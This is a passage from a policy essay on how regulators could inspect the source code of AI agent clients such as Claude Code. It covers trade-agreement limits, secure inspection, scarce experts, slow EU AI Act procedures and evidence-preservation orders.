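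These clauses often restrict regulators less than they seem to. The North American agreement expressly allows a regulator to demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection, provided the regulator protects the code from unauthorized disclosure. A Canadian authority that suspected an American client of secret uploads could therefore ask to see the relevant code. A Canadian rule requiring every agent vendor to deposit the source code of each release before selling it would be harder to reconcile with the agreement. The EU has accepted source code clauses, with exceptions, in its agreements with Japan and Britain, but it has no such agreement with the United States, where most of the major agent vendors are based.

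The exception is arguably still too narrow. Regulators often need to inspect software before they suspect a problem, and undocumented behavior is hard to suspect from the documentation. In 2023 the US government withdrew its support for source code clauses in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted to keep room for domestic regulation.

#### Copies of the code

A regulator that collects source code from every major vendor becomes a tempting target for spies and criminals. It may also know about flaws that the vendor hasn't fixed. The Huawei centre dealt with this by doing its core work only in a secure building that both the government and Huawei had approved. New recruits worked under escort until they had their clearance, which typically took six months. Because of these precautions, the staff could do less of their core work when the pandemic limited how many people could be in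 the building.

The safest option is for inspectors to read the code on the vendor's premises, compile it there on machines they bring, and leave with only its hash. Code can also leak without an inspection, as when Anthropic accidentally published half a million lines of Claude Code.

#### Too few experts

Reading unfamiliar code takes rare skills, and people who have them can earn more elsewhere. The Huawei centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and a budget for about 40, and the HCSEC Oversight Board expected hiring to be difficult the next year. In 2018 the centre completed about one product evaluation per employee. It aimed to examine each relevant product at least every two years.

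Claude Code has about 365 releases a year. Reading each one from scratch at the Huawei centre's pace would take more than 350 people for this one product. Inspectors could instead read one release in full, have AI models compare the rest, and spend their own time on changes to telemetry, uploads and permissions. The Huawei centre also relied heavily on its own automated tools, which the NCSC credited with increasing its productivity and the depth of its analysis.

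Regulators could save more effort by letting outsiders find the leads. Anyone can capture a client's traffic and report suspicious behavior to a regulator, which alone can demand the server's code and an explanation. The Volkswagen case followed this pattern largely by chance. A regulator could do it deliberately by setting up a channel for researchers' reports and promising to answer them.

#### Slow procedures

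Inspections are slow, and a harness can change in minutes. If a national authority in the EU suspects that a vendor the AI Office supervises has broken the AI Act, it can ask the office to step in. Under the European Commission's text, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Claude Code would have about 120 releases in that time. A model provider that faces a fine also gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. These delays protect companies from hasty accusations, and a regulator that skipped them would probably lose in court.

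In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures against a model provider before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. A privacy-invading client probably wouldn't meet that standard, and the client isn't a model.

A less demanding remedy is for the regulator to order the vendor to preserve evidence, then take as long as necessary to examine it. The order to X to preserve its documents about Grok is an example. For a harness, the order would cover every client release, the history of every remote setting and which accounts received it, the server's prompt templates and the routing rules. If a regulator had sent xAI such an order on the day cereblab published, the company could still have switched off the uploads the next day, which was right for its users, but it would have had to keep the records of who had been affected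 and why the feature existed.
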